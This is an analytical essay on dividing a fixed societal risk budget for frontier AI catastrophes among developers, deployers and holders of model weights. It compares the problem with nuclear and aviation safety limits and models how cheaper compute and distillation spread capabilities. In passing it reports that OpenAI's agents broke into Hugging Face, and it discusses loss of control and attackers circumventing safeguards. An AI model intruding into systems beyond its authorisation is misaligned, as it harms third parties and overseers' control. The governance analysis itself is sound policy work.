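# How the spread of frontier AI capabilities shrinks each actor's share of a fixed risk budget

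## Risk budgets, shares and actors

A risk budget is a fixed total of risk that a society accepts from an activity and divides among everyone who engages in it. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, the risk is of a catastrophe, such as a pandemic that someone starts with a model's help or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Suppose, for illustration, that society accepts a 1% chance of such a catastrophe per year and that five companies can build a model capable of contributing to one. Each company may then run a risk of about 0.2% a year, and a regulator could perhaps visit all five to check. If five thousand organisations come to have the same capability, each may run a risk of only about 0.0002% a year, and it is doubtful whether any of them could keep its risk that low or prove that it had. No public authority has set such a total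 for AI, but the budget helps in reasoning about what happens when cheaper computing, copying and open publication spread a dangerous capability to more actors.

### From tolerance to budget

The reasoning starts from risk tolerance, a level of risk that someone has decided not to exceed. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, define it as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They want regulators to set it through a democratic process and, in the long run, to express it as probability times severity per unit of time. The unit of time matters because a constant 1% chance per year comes to about 39% over fifty years, so a tolerance of "1%" is ambiguous without a time period.

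Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, does not distinguish rare catastrophes from regular smaller losses. A 1% yearly chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as ten thousand certain deaths every year, but few people would treat the two as the same problem. A risk tolerance can instead fix the severity and limit only the probability. Campos and colleagues allow this in the short term, while severity remains hard to quantify. Their example is a ceiling of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This kind of tolerance is also easier to divide among actors, because each actor's risk is then a probability of the same kind of event.

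Other industries have long had numerical tolerances. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. It also cites thresholds for British nuclear plants, where a risk of death is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

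Both limits, however, apply per flight hour or per plant-year, so the number of accidents they permit rises with every added aircraft or plant. A budget for catastrophes is a fixed total that does not grow when another operator arrives. Aviation and nuclear power show that authorities can put a number on acceptable risk, but they are therefore weaker precedents for dividing a fixed total among a growing number of actors.

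### One developer's budget and everybody's

Campos and colleagues describe a quantified risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may "spend" as they build models. A developer divides this budget among capabilities. If it wants to improve its model's coding, it sets aside a larger part for the cyberattacks that better coding makes possible. It then sets two thresholds for each part, one on a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and one on a measurable sign that the safeguards work. In their example, which they call fictional, a developer whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must maintain a specified level of information security to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year.

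Any two of the risk tolerance, the danger threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Campos and colleagues add that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust. A developer that cannot reach the required safeguard level has to pause development. Campos and colleagues concede that these numerical links are hard to establish with current methods.

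A later, more mathematical version has an even narrower scope, covering only a single deployed system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define the system's risk R as its expected harm over a stated period. They set separate risk allowances for its data, hardware and model, and require that R not exceed B, the sum of these allowances. A society-wide budget needs the same inequality.

Extending the budget to all developers exposes an ambiguity in Campos and colleagues' account. The tolerance belongs to society as a whole, but an individual developer uses it. If each of five developers takes a 1% annual tolerance as its own allowance, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes the damage is nearly 5% a year. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, notes that scholars mostly discuss the processes of individual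 companies, but "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively".

A company's management can see every part of its risk budget, work out the total, and cut the allowance for biology to make room for coding. No one can do this across companies. Working out the total would require comparable risk estimates from each company, and Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure AI risk so that it remains comparable and captures accumulation across the whole ecosystem. Caputo and colleagues add that systems from different developers may interact and cause harms that no single developer foresaw. Adding up separate estimates would miss these harms.

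A company's risk allowance now also depends on how many rivals it has. It can do the same things it did last year and still exceed its allowance because a sixth company has reached the same capability.

Caputo and colleagues would leave the acceptable level of risk to public deliberation and governments, since companies under competitive pressure have reasons to cut corners. They sketch a "risk budget approach" in which each company picks its own safeguards, as long as its system ends up in an acceptable risk tier. This rewards companies that find cheap ways to reduce risk. It does not settle how to divide the total risk among companies, and equal shares are the simplest option but not the only one.

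### What developers have published

Companies are a long way from doing any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on catastrophic risk against 65 criteria. For defining a risk tolerance at all, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and the other nine companies below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a product of probability and severity, or documented a process for setting it.

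Some companies have specified how severe a harm must be to count, but not what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept, and a risk budget cannot be divided among actors without one.

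These scores grade documents, and a company may manage risk better than its policy suggests. The criteria are also demanding, and they are based on a framework developed under the lead of Campos and Papadatos, who also co-wrote the assessment. The absence of probabilities is a more reliable finding than the percentages, since anyone can check the twelve documents for them.

*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, gave xAI 50% for a fully quantified tolerance and gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta 0%. xAI released its final policy in August. Stelling and colleagues note that it had dropped specific capability thresholds from the draft, which may explain the lower mark. By November the Institute was describing xAI's numerical limits in terms of test results: the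 model should answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. Converting such rates into a yearly chance of catastrophe would require a model of who asks the questions and what they do with the answers.

Most developers rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these are a proxy for risk that often neglects the surrounding threats. Caputo and colleagues see why developers use them, since capability tests are fairly simple to run and numerical risk estimates for some harms would have unacceptably large error bars.

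Developers have since revised their policies but have not clearly moved to a shared budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable systemic risk, with safety margins. The April version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still begins by identifying capability levels. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) with Californian and European rules in mind. It includes sections on accepting systemic risk and on risk tiers, but calls the company's older Preparedness Framework the foundation. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' fuller frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and advised Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk.

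In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it judges at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. Later that month it proposed limits for the whole industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and one of the shared measures would be how accurately the model predicts text. A risk budget also needs a common rule for all leading developers, but this one limits how capable each model may be, and any number of developers could comply with it at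 once.

### Who counts as an actor

Dividing a risk budget among actors requires counting those that have the capability. Having a capability can mean developing a model, serving it to others, possessing a copy of its weights (the numerical parameters of the trained model), or using it.

In another invented case, one company trains a model with a dangerous skill in biology and offers it to the public. Two cloud companies receive copies and offer it too. A foreign intelligence service steals a fourth copy and keeps it for its own use. A million customers use the model through the three public services. A single training run has then produced one developer, three servers, four possessors and more than a million users.

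Which actors to count depends on how the catastrophe would happen. Campos and colleagues point out that loss of control could occur during training, and for that risk one counts developers. For theft or open publication, one counts everyone who has the weights, because they can run the model without its developer's filters. Misuse through a public service is harder to classify. The customer supplies the intent, but the provider decides what gets through, so one can assign the whole risk to the provider and keep the count at three as long as the provider's controls hold. Caputo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attackers could remove or circumvent existing safeguards. Where that is easy, each customer should be counted as if they had the weights.

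Any rule for dividing the risk budget should assign each route to catastrophe to only one kind of actor. Holding both the company serving the model and its customer responsible for the same attack would count one event against the budget twice.

Even the smallest of these counts is approximate. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers with published frameworks, named six more that had promised one but not delivered it, and mentioned Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had done neither. This list of twenty developers is incomplete, and being on it doesn't mean that a developer's models have any particular dangerous capability.

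### A fixed level of capability

Counting the actors who have a capability also requires specifying a fixed level of that capability. Frontier capability advances when a leading developer builds a model that can do something no earlier model could, and at first that developer may be the only one with the new capability. Diffusion is the spread of a fixed level of capability from its first developer to others. Both happen at the same time, but they call for different remedies. A ceiling on the most advanced models would slow the frontier's advance, but capabilities below the ceiling could continue to spread.

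The same model can also become more capable over time. Caputo and colleagues warn that models which seemed incapable at release may become dangerous later, as people connect them to better tools or let them compute for longer on each problem. Everyone who already has such a model could then cross the threshold together, even if nobody trains a new one.

### Notation

Four symbols are enough for the arithmetic:

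- **B** is the budget: the total probability per year of a catastrophe of stated severity that society accepts from all actors together.
- **N** is the number of holders of the capability in question.
- **p** is one holder's own probability per year of causing that catastrophe.
- **p_min** is the lowest p that a holder can reach with the safeguards available to it.

When shares are equal and small, each holder can comply only if p_min, the lowest risk it can achieve, is no larger than its share, B/N. Safeguards cost money, so p_min may differ a lot between rich and poor holders. Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

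B is fixed by assumption, because letting it rise with N from the start would hide the effect of adding holders, though a society might reasonably accept more risk as the benefits of AI grow. Stelling and colleagues found no company that published probability or severity scores for its models of how harm might occur, so any value for p or p_min is, for now, an estimate or an illustration.

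## How each share shrinks as actors are added

### The equal share

Suppose that N holders each have the same probability p of causing the catastrophe in a given year, and that a failure at one makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. A particular holder then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. Society accepts a probability B that at least one of them fails, so the largest p that fits the budget satisfies

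1 − (1 − p)^N = B

and the equal share is

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N).

For a small budget, each holder's share is almost exactly B/N. With a hypothetical budget of 0.1% a year, or about one catastrophe in a thousand years on average, and five holders, the exact share is 0.02001%. Simple division gives 0.02%, which is slightly more cautious.

Simple division also works when the holders' failures are connected. The chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. So if each of N holders keeps its chance of failure within B/N, the chance that any of them fails stays within B. Statisticians use both formulas to limit the chance of any false alarm when they run many tests at once. With a 5% limit and ten tests, the exact formula allows each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.512%, and simple division allows 0.5%.

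| Holders | Equal share of an invented 0.1% budget | Total yearly risk if every holder stays at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.002% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.00002% | 63% |

If fifty holders each run the 0.02% annual risk that was acceptable for five, their total risk is about 1% a year, ten times the budget, even though none of them has become more careless. Five thousand such holders would cause one catastrophe a year on average, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

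If N doubles every year, each holder has to halve its risk every year to keep total risk constant. After ten years, its risk must be about a thousandth of what it was. If N grows by 25% a year, each holder only has to cut its risk by 20% a year. A 30% yearly cut by every holder would be good progress by most standards, but if the number of holders doubled each year, total risk would still rise by 40% a year.

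A regulator also has to set the shares in advance. Suppose it divides the year's budget equally among the holders it counts in January and gives every newcomer a share of the same size. If the number of holders grows at a constant percentage rate and doubles by December, the year's total will be about 44% over budget.

Aviation engineers have divided a total risk in this way. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for aircraft systems was less than one accident per ten million flight-hours. Engineers assumed that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that can cause a fatal accident, so each condition's share was one in a billion flight-hours, the same figure as in the American aviation rule.

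The 100 was an assumption, and the limit does not change with the number of failure conditions in a particular aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, keeps probability values that date from the Concorde programme but says they are not accident-rate goals. The FAA justifies the values by aircraft's safety record in service. A budget of one catastrophe in a thousand years cannot be checked in the same way, because even if the holders' total risk were ten times too high, there would be a 74% chance of thirty years without a catastrophe.

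### The lowest reachable risk

Equal division stops working when each share falls below p_min, the lowest risk a holder can reach. A budget of B can therefore cover at most B/p_min holders. If p_min is 0.01% a year (another invented number), a budget of 0.1% can cover ten. An eleventh raises the lowest possible total to 0.11%. A regulator could set a limit of 0.009% for each of the eleven, but none of them could meet it.

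It is hard to think of a dangerous technology with a p_min of zero. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study *The Future of Nuclear Power*, Ansolabehere, Deutch and colleagues (2003) did not believe that any reactor design was totally free of risk, partly for technical reasons and partly because even a good design needs skilled people to run it.

Better safeguards let the budget support more holders. Halving p_min doubles the number it can support, and a 20% yearly fall in p_min raises that number by 25% each year. Whether the budget holds then depends on whether p_min falls fast enough to offset growth in the number of holders.

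In reality, p_min differs between holders, although we have used the same value for all of them so far. Suppose five wealthy companies can each get down to 0.005% a year, while newcomers with smaller security teams can only reach 0.025%. The five companies together use a quarter of the 0.1% budget, and three newcomers use up the rest. In general, the holders' lowest reachable risks must add up to no more than B, so the number of holders a budget can support depends on who they are. If capabilities reach careful and well-funded organisations first, an estimate based on the early holders' average p_min will overstate how many more can join.

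### Proving compliance

A holder may keep its risk within its share but be unable to show it. Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. At a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. With fifty holders, each share is 0.002%, so each holder would need about 150,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 237,000 trials.

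The share is a probability per year, so the most direct trial is one holder operating for one year. If fifty holders pooled their records, they would need 3,000 years to test whether they meet it. Adding holders shrinks the share as fast as it adds to the yearly experience, so the wait stays at 3/B years, where B is the total budget. A pooled record also measures only the average risk. If forty-nine holders pose no risk and the fiftieth poses a 0.1% risk, the average is a compliant 0.002%, but the fiftieth holder has used the whole budget.

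Developers can collect trials much faster by testing one part of the system, for example by paying people to try to get dangerous instructions out of a model. If 150,000 independent attempts all failed, the developer could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.002% of such attempts succeed. But if real attackers made a thousand attempts a year, the chance of at least one success could still be almost 2% a year. Showing that this yearly chance is below 0.002% would take about 150 million clean trials.

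The developer may need far fewer trials because most successful attempts would not lead to a catastrophe, but it then has to estimate what fraction would. The trials must also resemble the real attempts. A thousand slight variations of one attack are not a thousand independent trials, and a determined attacker looks for the weak point that the testers missed.

Another way to save trials is to split the catastrophe into steps. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest asking different experts about different stages of a biological attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it. They want to make it harder for a company to get the overall estimate it wants, but the method would also reduce the number of trials needed. If an attack requires five steps, about thirty clean trials of each step would suggest that the step succeeds less than 10%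 of the time. Multiplying the five rates gives a success rate below 0.001% for the whole attack, from only about 150 trials.

This multiplication is valid only if success at one step does not make success at the next more likely. An attacker skilled enough to acquire a pathogen is probably also better than average at the later steps. Aircraft engineers multiply probabilities too, and the FAA cautions that the independence they assume "may not exist in the practical sense". It calls for specific studies of whether, for instance, a fire or a maintenance error could disable several systems at once.

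Without enough trials, a holder must rely on modelling and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds for AI. There is little data from past incidents, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which know more about malicious groups. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions about developing and releasing models, but not to determine them until the estimates improve.

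Smaller shares require better estimates. If an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a holder with a share of 0.002% needs a central estimate of 0.0002% to be reasonably sure of complying. Koessler and colleagues also warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, and that regulators may have to make their own. If they do, going from five holders to fifty would require ten times as many difficult investigations, each of which would have to establish a risk ten times smaller.

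### Failures with a common cause

The equal-share formula assumes that holders fail independently, but many will have the same weaknesses. They may run copies of one model, buy the same security software or rely on the same training method. Suppose that a fraction β of each holder's risk comes from a cause that strikes all of them at once, while the rest is independent. The common cause adds its risk to the total only once, however many holders there are. The total is then about βp + N(1 − β)p, and the share becomes

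p ≈ B / (β + N(1 − β)).

| Holders | Share if no risk is in common | Share if half is in common | Share if 90% is in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.033% | 0.071% |
| 50 | 0.002% | 0.0039% | 0.017% |
| 5,000 | 0.00002% | 0.00004% | 0.0002% |

These figures again use the invented budget of 0.1%. Common causes make each share larger, but for large N the gain levels off at a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is 2 when half the risk is in common and 10 when 90% is. Once the gain levels off, the share again falls in inverse proportion to the number of holders. It stops falling only if all the risk is in common. With a p_min of 0.01%, the budget would allow ten holders if their risks were fully independent, 19 if half of their risk were in common, and 91 if 90% were.

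In aviation, common causes of failure raise the risk of catastrophe, because an aircraft has backup systems and a catastrophe usually requires several of them to fail together. AI developers do not serve as backups for each other. If one failure anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, then for a given risk per holder, the chance of catastrophe is lower when failures coincide than when they happen separately.

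That conclusion depends on treating ten simultaneous failures as one catastrophe. If ten developers lost control of their systems on the same day, the damage might be much worse than if one did. A budget for a catastrophe of a stated severity would not account for the extra damage unless society set a second budget for the larger event. A single actor can also do little about a flaw it shares with all the others, so the risk from that flaw may limit how far it can reduce its own risk.

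Shared uncertainty is easy to confuse with a shared cause, but it lowers the combined risk much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a widely used safety method does not work. If it fails, each holder independently runs a 1% yearly risk, and if it works, they run none. Each holder's overall risk is then 0.1% a year. Fifty holders together have a yearly risk of just under 4%, compared with 4.9% if their risks were fully independent. The reduction is small because, even when the method fails for everyone, each holder still has its own separate chance of an accident.

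### Newcomers without new users

A new actor does not always add risk. Suppose five companies serve 100 million users, and each user is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whichever company they choose. If five more companies join with equally good safeguards and only take users from the first five, the total risk stays the same. Each company's risk halves because it has half as many users, so it meets its smaller share of the budget without doing anything.

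This works best for misuse by customers who would have found a provider anyway. It doesn't work for theft or for loss of control during training, because each new company adds another copy to steal and another training run that could go wrong.

Even for misuse, it assumes that each attacker tries only one company. If every company stops 99% of attackers but an attacker can try ten companies, the chance that at least one lets the attacker through rises from 1% to nearly 10%, even though the companies' total number of users hasn't grown.

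A newcomer may also argue that it adds no risk because its users would otherwise have gone to a rival, but the rival could say the same about the newcomer. Koessler and colleagues raise a related question about whether a company's risk estimate should take into account the models it expects its competitors to release. They warn that if it should, each company could behave recklessly in part because it expects the others to. A fixed budget avoids these problems by dividing the total risk among the holders, regardless of who came first.

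### Unequal shares

A regulator could also give more of the budget to some holders than to others. Suppose it gives 90% of a 0.1% budget to five established companies and the rest to forty-five newcomers. Each established company may then run a risk of 0.018%, close to the 0.02% it had when only five companies shared the budget equally. Each newcomer gets about 0.0002%, a ninth of an equal share, and may have no way of meeting that limit.

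Unequal shares can be useful when holders differ in how far they can reduce their risk. American rocket launch rules offer a precedent. Each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) once had its own limit of 30 in a million. Koessler and colleagues recount that a combined limit of 100 in a million later replaced these, leaving the overall limit about the same. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no other danger would have failed the separate limits but passes the combined one.

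Holders could get the same flexibility by trading their shares. A company that can cheaply reduce its risk would sell part of its share to one that can't. Trading lets the holders use the whole budget, but their lowest reachable risks still can't add up to more than B. If ten holders, each with a p_min of 0.01%, have already used up a 0.1% budget, an eleventh can join only if one of them leaves.

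### When the first developer is already too dangerous

If each developer's risk is very high, one more developer adds little to the total risk. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger had criticised judging developers only by the risk they add to everyone else's, and a reader replied with an example. In it, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent system that could kill everyone, and only a 10% chance of making such a system safe. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, because a safe system would prevent dangerous ones from following.

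If a single developer has an 80% chance of building the system, and the system has a 90% chance of causing disaster once built, the chance of disaster is 72%. With two developers, the chance that at least one builds the system is 96%, and the chance of disaster is 86.4%. With three, these figures are 99.2% and 89.28%. The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because one of the other two would almost certainly have built the system anyway.

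The calculation is correct, but the first developer's 72% chance of disaster is already 720 times the invented budget of 0.1%. If each developer instead had a 0.1% chance of building the system, the chance of disaster would be about 0.09% with one developer, 0.18% with two and 0.27% with three. At the low levels of risk that a society might accept, each developer adds nearly as much risk as the one before.

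The high-risk case also shows why the effect of removing one developer is a poor measure of its share. If just one of the three withdrew, the risk would fall by only 2.88 points. The three reductions add up to less than 9 points, out of a total risk of over 89.

### A growing fleet of reactors

The MIT study of nuclear power divided a fixed total risk among a growing number of reactors. Ansolabehere and colleagues considered a world with 1,000 to 1,500 large reactors by the middle of the century, up from the equivalent of 366. They wanted to keep what they called today's standard, less than one serious release of radioactivity in fifty years from the whole industry. They wrote that this would require a tenfold drop in the frequency of serious accidents to reactor cores, from one in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000.

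MIT's safety chapter assumes 40,000 reactor-years of operation between 2005 and 2055. At one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, that gives four expected accidents, but the chapter's target is one or fewer. A tenfold reduction in the accident rate lowers the expected number to 0.4.

Growth of the fleet accounts for only part of this tenfold cut in risk per reactor. The world had a little over 400 reactors at the time, and running 400 for fifty years gives 20,000 reactor-years and two expected accidents. Growth therefore doubled the expected number to four, and halving the risk per reactor would have been enough to offset it. Getting down to one expected accident requires a fourfold cut, and the rest is a safety margin.

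The study also sets nearly the same total limit for releases of radioactivity in its overview as for core damage in its safety chapter. According to a note in that chapter, the containment building fails in about one in ten cases of core damage. Four core accidents would then lead to about 0.4 large releases, so existing reactors could have met the limit on releases without any improvement, at least on average. A budget therefore has to specify which event it covers before it can be divided.

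The overview's limit also covers the whole fuel cycle, including plants that reprocess used fuel. The authors judged that reprocessing plants have accidents much more often than reactors, and they knew of only one probabilistic risk analysis of fuel-cycle facilities. They recommended a fuel cycle without reprocessing, mainly because it was cheaper and made it harder to divert material for weapons. Omitting reprocessing would also leave more of the limit for the reactors.

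The number of reactors needed to supply a given amount of power depends on their size. The study discusses a smaller type of reactor, about four of which would replace one large one. If these supplied a third of the power, a fleet with the output of 1,000 large reactors would have about 2,000 reactors, two-thirds of them small. A fixed limit per reactor would then permit twice as many accidents as it would for 1,000 large ones. An accident at a small reactor might do less damage, but a count of accidents would not show this.

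Nuclear power had an advantage that AI developers lack, because designers of advanced reactors claimed they could already meet the stricter limit. The study found the claims plausible but in need of verification. Operating experience could barely test even the existing limit. American plants had suffered one core accident in 2,679 reactor-years, a much worse rate than the one in 10,000 that experts had calculated. Even if the experts were right, though, the chance of at least one accident in that time was nearly one in four. By the rule of three, proving the stricter limit from experience would take about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, more than seven times the total that the study expected worldwide over fifty years.

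## How cheaper computing, better algorithms and distillation add developers

The number of organisations able to train an AI model of a given ability can grow as the price of training falls, without the years of visible construction that a nuclear reactor requires. Training a program to sort photographs into categories with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how such price falls affect the number of developers.

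### From money to performance

In the model, a developer invests i dollars in a training run. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations b the money buys, so b = f_h(i). The training algorithm determines what performance p those operations produce, so p = f_a(b). Together,

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so the same investment yields higher performance every year. These gains multiply. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as last year, and a better algorithm needs a third as much computing to reach a given performance, the cost of reaching that performance falls by a factor of 4.5.

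Performance here means a direct measurement, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is something useful or harmful the model can do, such as writing a working program. Capabilities can appear abruptly as performance rises, so the price of reaching a given performance may fall for years before anyone learns that a dangerous capability comes with it.

As prices fall, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given sum also buys more performance, including for those who were already ahead (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues examine how these effects play out for three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier. Secondary actors, such as companies that build AI into their products, spend significant sums but do not try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals,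 academics and small collaborative projects.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leading developer spends $100 million on each training run, a mid-sized company $5 million and a university group $100,000, and that the cost of training a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. The leading developer can afford a capability that would cost $300 million today after about nine months, the company after two years and nine months, and the university group after a little over five years. By then, the leading developer's $100 million buys performance that would have cost $300 billion at the start.

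The company follows two years behind the leading developer because it spends a twentieth as much. The delay in years is ln(r)/ln(g), where r is the leader's budget divided by the follower's and g is the factor by which the price falls each year. If the price fell by a factor of 24 a year instead of 4.5, the company would follow after eleven months.

Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to be the first to encounter most of the dangerous capabilities, because these probably require high performance, but they allow for exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar specialised tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The first developer may also fail to notice what its model can do. If the danger is discovered only after the model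 is widely available, many actors will already have the capability.

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. OpenAI's spending on a single training run rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4, released in 2023. The computing used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

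This growth in spending widens the leaders' performance advantage, but it doesn't stop others from reaching a level the leaders have already passed. Every developer that reaches that level counts against the risk budget.

### How fast training gets cheaper

The hardware part is easier to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Adjusted for inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance.

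Newcomers that rent chips may face rising prices for a while. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a surge in demand in 2026 raised the rental price of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, by 40%.

Algorithms have probably contributed more than hardware, but estimates of how much more differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed to reach a set level of performance halved every eight to nine months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year, which later writers usually round to 3. The study covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, not the later training that teaches it to follow instructions or reason at length.

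Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at a central estimate of 6x a year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training computing F as

C = k ln F + b,

where k is the gain from more computing and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a fixed C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their averages were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives about 6.

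To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes by the same method. They had enough data for only three, all from Meta's Llama series. Llama 2 alone gives about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x, and statistical error widens the range to between 1x and 50x. They were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it.

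The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less computing than any earlier model. Across scores, the computing needed falls by a median of 16x a year and a weighted average of close to 60x. The paper's overall judgement, which also takes other studies into account, is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

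Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as progress. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how much a developer gains from its own computing, so they left out models they knew were distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of stronger ones. MIRI included distilled models. A follower can learn from existing models and knows that the goal is reachable, while a developer at the frontier has neither advantage. The catch-up rate is therefore more relevant to the number of holders, even if it is a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves.

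It is also less reliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports estimates from 2x a year at one score to about 30,000x at another. Such extremes can arise when the first model to reach a score is inefficient. xAI's Grok 3 was the first in the data to reach a score of 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with much less computing, though algorithms had not improved that much in a week. Without Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the weighted average drops from 57x to 44x, while the median stays at 16x.

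Newer models may also do well partly because their developers prepared them for the tests, or because they reason for longer before answering, which moves some of the computing from training to use. A critic who raised several of these objections in the comments still forecast that the computing needed to reach one high score would fall thirteenfold over the next year.

A 2025 comparison suggests that rates of this order are possible. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, did better on tests and took about a tenth of the computing power to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay of its author's own views, gives a best guess of 10x a year for the rate, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

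*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates that suggest a slower rate, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The 8 months come from pre-training data, the 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the 7½ months from what people pay to run models. Because the three don't measure the same thing, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

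### Better data and larger scale

Much of the gain credited to better algorithms probably comes from better training data. Developers have replaced raw web text with text they select, rewrite or generate to teach the skills they want. This matters for the spread of capabilities because a newcomer can use a published algorithm for free but has to buy good data, produce it or copy it from someone else's model.

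Some improvements also help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much computing as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and about a twenty-sixth as much at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale and for models of 2023 size, to this change of design.

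If most progress is like this, a fixed capability becomes cheaper quickly while it still takes a large training run, and more slowly once it needs only a small one. The access effect would then reach other well-funded companies sooner than you would expect from a simple 6x or 16x, and individuals later. The evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

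The pattern may also be temporary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were scaling up. If computing became scarce, they might find better algorithms for small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

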